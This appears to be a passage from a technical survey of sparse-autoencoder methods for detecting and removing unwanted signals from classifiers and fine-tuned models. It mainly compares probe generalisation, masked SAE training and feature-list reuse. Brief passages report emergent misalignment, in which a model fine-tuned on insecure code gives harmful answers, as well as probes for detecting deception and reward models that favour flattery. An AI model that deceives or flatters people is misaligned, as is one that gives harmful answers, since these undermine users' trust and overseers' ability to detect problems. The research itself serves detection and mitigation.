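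Probes on a few SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they would have less capacity to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on familiar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

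The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which contains all the features but not the SAE error. With the original SAEs, these probes lost 0.0018 in AUC on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. After the extra training, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. A developer who checked only familiar data would have concluded that the error was unimportant. Editing methods that pass only the edited reconstruction to the classifier, such as Ahsan and colleagues' muting, risk the same unnoticed loss on unfamiliar data. SHIFT avoids this risk by keeping the error, but it also keeps any unwanted signal the error contains.

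Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts poorly or lack some of them, which is plausible given that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. Or accidental patterns may have features as clear as those of the intended signal, so a sparse probe would not favour either. If this last explanation is right, editing could help, because a person could remove the features for accidental patterns.

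The researchers did something similar before the main experiment. One of the features that separated the two training collections was for question marks, and from this they realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They then made the formatting of the two collections uniform. This also helped the linear probes, so the comparison understates how useful the SAE was. Because the formatting difference had already been removed, the experiment also cannot show whether deleting the question-mark feature would have worked. One could test this by training a linear probe on the original prompts, deleting the formatting features, and comparing its performance on the unfamiliar prompts with that of a probe trained on the cleaned prompts.

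Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find an accidental signal in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A punctuation feature had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They later found the same signal without an SAE, by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. A developer could inspect a probe this way before deciding to train an SAE. SAE features still have the advantage that they can show several signals separately, whereas the probe combines everything it uses into a single score.

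Partly because of these results, Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to research on improving SAEs, though they still see SAEs as useful for finding unexpected problems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's move towards methods it can test on concrete tasks with current models.

### Training SAEs on masked text

If SAE features fail on unfamiliar data because they have learned shortcuts, changing the SAE's training might help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* tested this by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". The study used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

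Masking improved the average AUC on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted tasks by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma when the SAE had 20 active features per token. Probes on the models' original vectors still did better in both cases, so these gains do not make SAE features the safer choice for unfamiliar data.

The same study reports SCR scores, here multiplied by 100, which are closer to the question of removing a signal:

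| Active features per token | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, masked | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

Masking raised the score in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it slightly in three. Because SCR is so unreliable, a direct test on a classifier would be more convincing. For example, one could edit a biographies classifier with masked and ordinary SAEs, then test each version on texts of another kind.

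Newer SAE designs have not closed the gap either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE types released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on the newer types did slightly better under ordinary conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied a similar idea to fine-tuning, which continues the training of the language model itself. In their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, a person first picks directions for unwanted concepts from SAE features or principal components. During training, the method projects these directions out of the model's vectors, much as DIAL does with image embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient passed back through the projection has no component along those directions. Training therefore does not push the earlier layers to represent more of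 the unwanted concepts at this point in the model, and the later layers have to learn the task without them.

The experiments covered three tasks. The best known tests emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation reduced these harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained for. The other two were multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue predicted the correct answer during training. Concept ablation required no changes to the training data in any of the three tasks.

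This is evidence that people can use a model's internal directions to influence what it learns from ambiguous data. It is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on frozen representations. With frozen representations, only the probe can adapt, so an unwanted signal can return only if it survived the edit. In fine-tuning, the whole model can adapt and might represent the same concept along a new direction. But fine-tuning can also improve the model's representation of the intended signal, which training a probe cannot do. The critics of the biographies test consider such follow-ups promising but still fairly artificial.

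### Reward models, deception, hate speech and clinical text

Unintended signals in these areas are harder to remove by deleting words, so they would make better tests of SAE editing. So far, the evidence is more about detecting these signals than removing them.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs helped to identify undesirable features that a preference model had learned. The critics of the biographies test knew of nobody who had deleted such features to make a reward model favour flattery less. Wu and colleagues' preference classifier is close to this setting, but their results do not show whether it relied less on length or flattery. To test for length, one could compare the classifier's accuracy on pairs where the better reply is longer and pairs where it is shorter, since the difference would shrink if the penalty worked.

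Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried SAE probes for detecting deception and found that linear probes did better. This comparison again tests SAE features as inputs to a probe. An editing experiment would instead delete certain features, such as those for the topic of the conversation, from a linear deception probe and test it on new topics.

For hate speech, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features to search for unwanted correlations in text collections. They ran the texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which features were active in each, and scored every pair of features $i$ and $j$ by

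$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 for features that occur independently and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features are each active in 2% of comments and both are active in 1.5%, the score is about 0.86. The researchers kept pairs with high scores whose descriptions had little to do with each other, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

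In 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, SAE features for offensive language tended to occur together with features for race, gender and religion. A hate-speech classifier trained on such comments could learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. SAE features can reveal such correlations without anyone specifying them beforehand. The researchers also hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 others. The SAE features revealed the correlations, while a language model reading the same texts found them in only some of ten shuffled versions.

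Jiang and colleagues' list of pairs could be a starting point for editing a classifier, although they do not edit one themselves, and a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. A developer could check how much each identity feature contributes to a trained classifier's score, delete those that contribute strongly, and measure false alarms on harmless comments that mention the groups.

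Evidence of generalisation is most limited for clinical text, because Wu and colleagues' diagnosis task involves no data shift. Testing their classifier on another hospital's records would show whether the edit helps with the kind of shift that motivated it.

### Reusing a list of features

None of the studies in the table takes the features selected for one classifier and deletes them from a classifier for another task. Several use the same SAE on many tasks, which avoids training a new one for each, but they select features separately for each task.

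The image methods come closest to selecting features that could be used for many tasks. Guimard and colleagues score features for gender with prompts that do not depend on the classification task, and Bărbălau and colleagues select features using only gender labels. SHIFT's list is more specific, because it contains only features that matter to one classifier and that a person judged irrelevant to one task. The professor–nurse list might lack a feature for "actress", which rarely matters for those two professions but could matter a lot for a classifier of performing artists. It might also contain features for hospital locations or academic subjects that another classifier needs.

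The biographies could be used to test, with little work, whether a list of deleted features transfers to a new task. One could delete the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from the Pythia classifier from one that distinguishes architects from journalists, then compare its worst-group accuracy with that of a classifier for which a person had chosen the features to delete for the new pair. Both classifiers would have to use the same layer and train on equally ambiguous data for the comparison to be fair. If the old list worked nearly as well, a developer could identify the gender features once and reuse them, which would remove much of the work SHIFT requires for each classifier.
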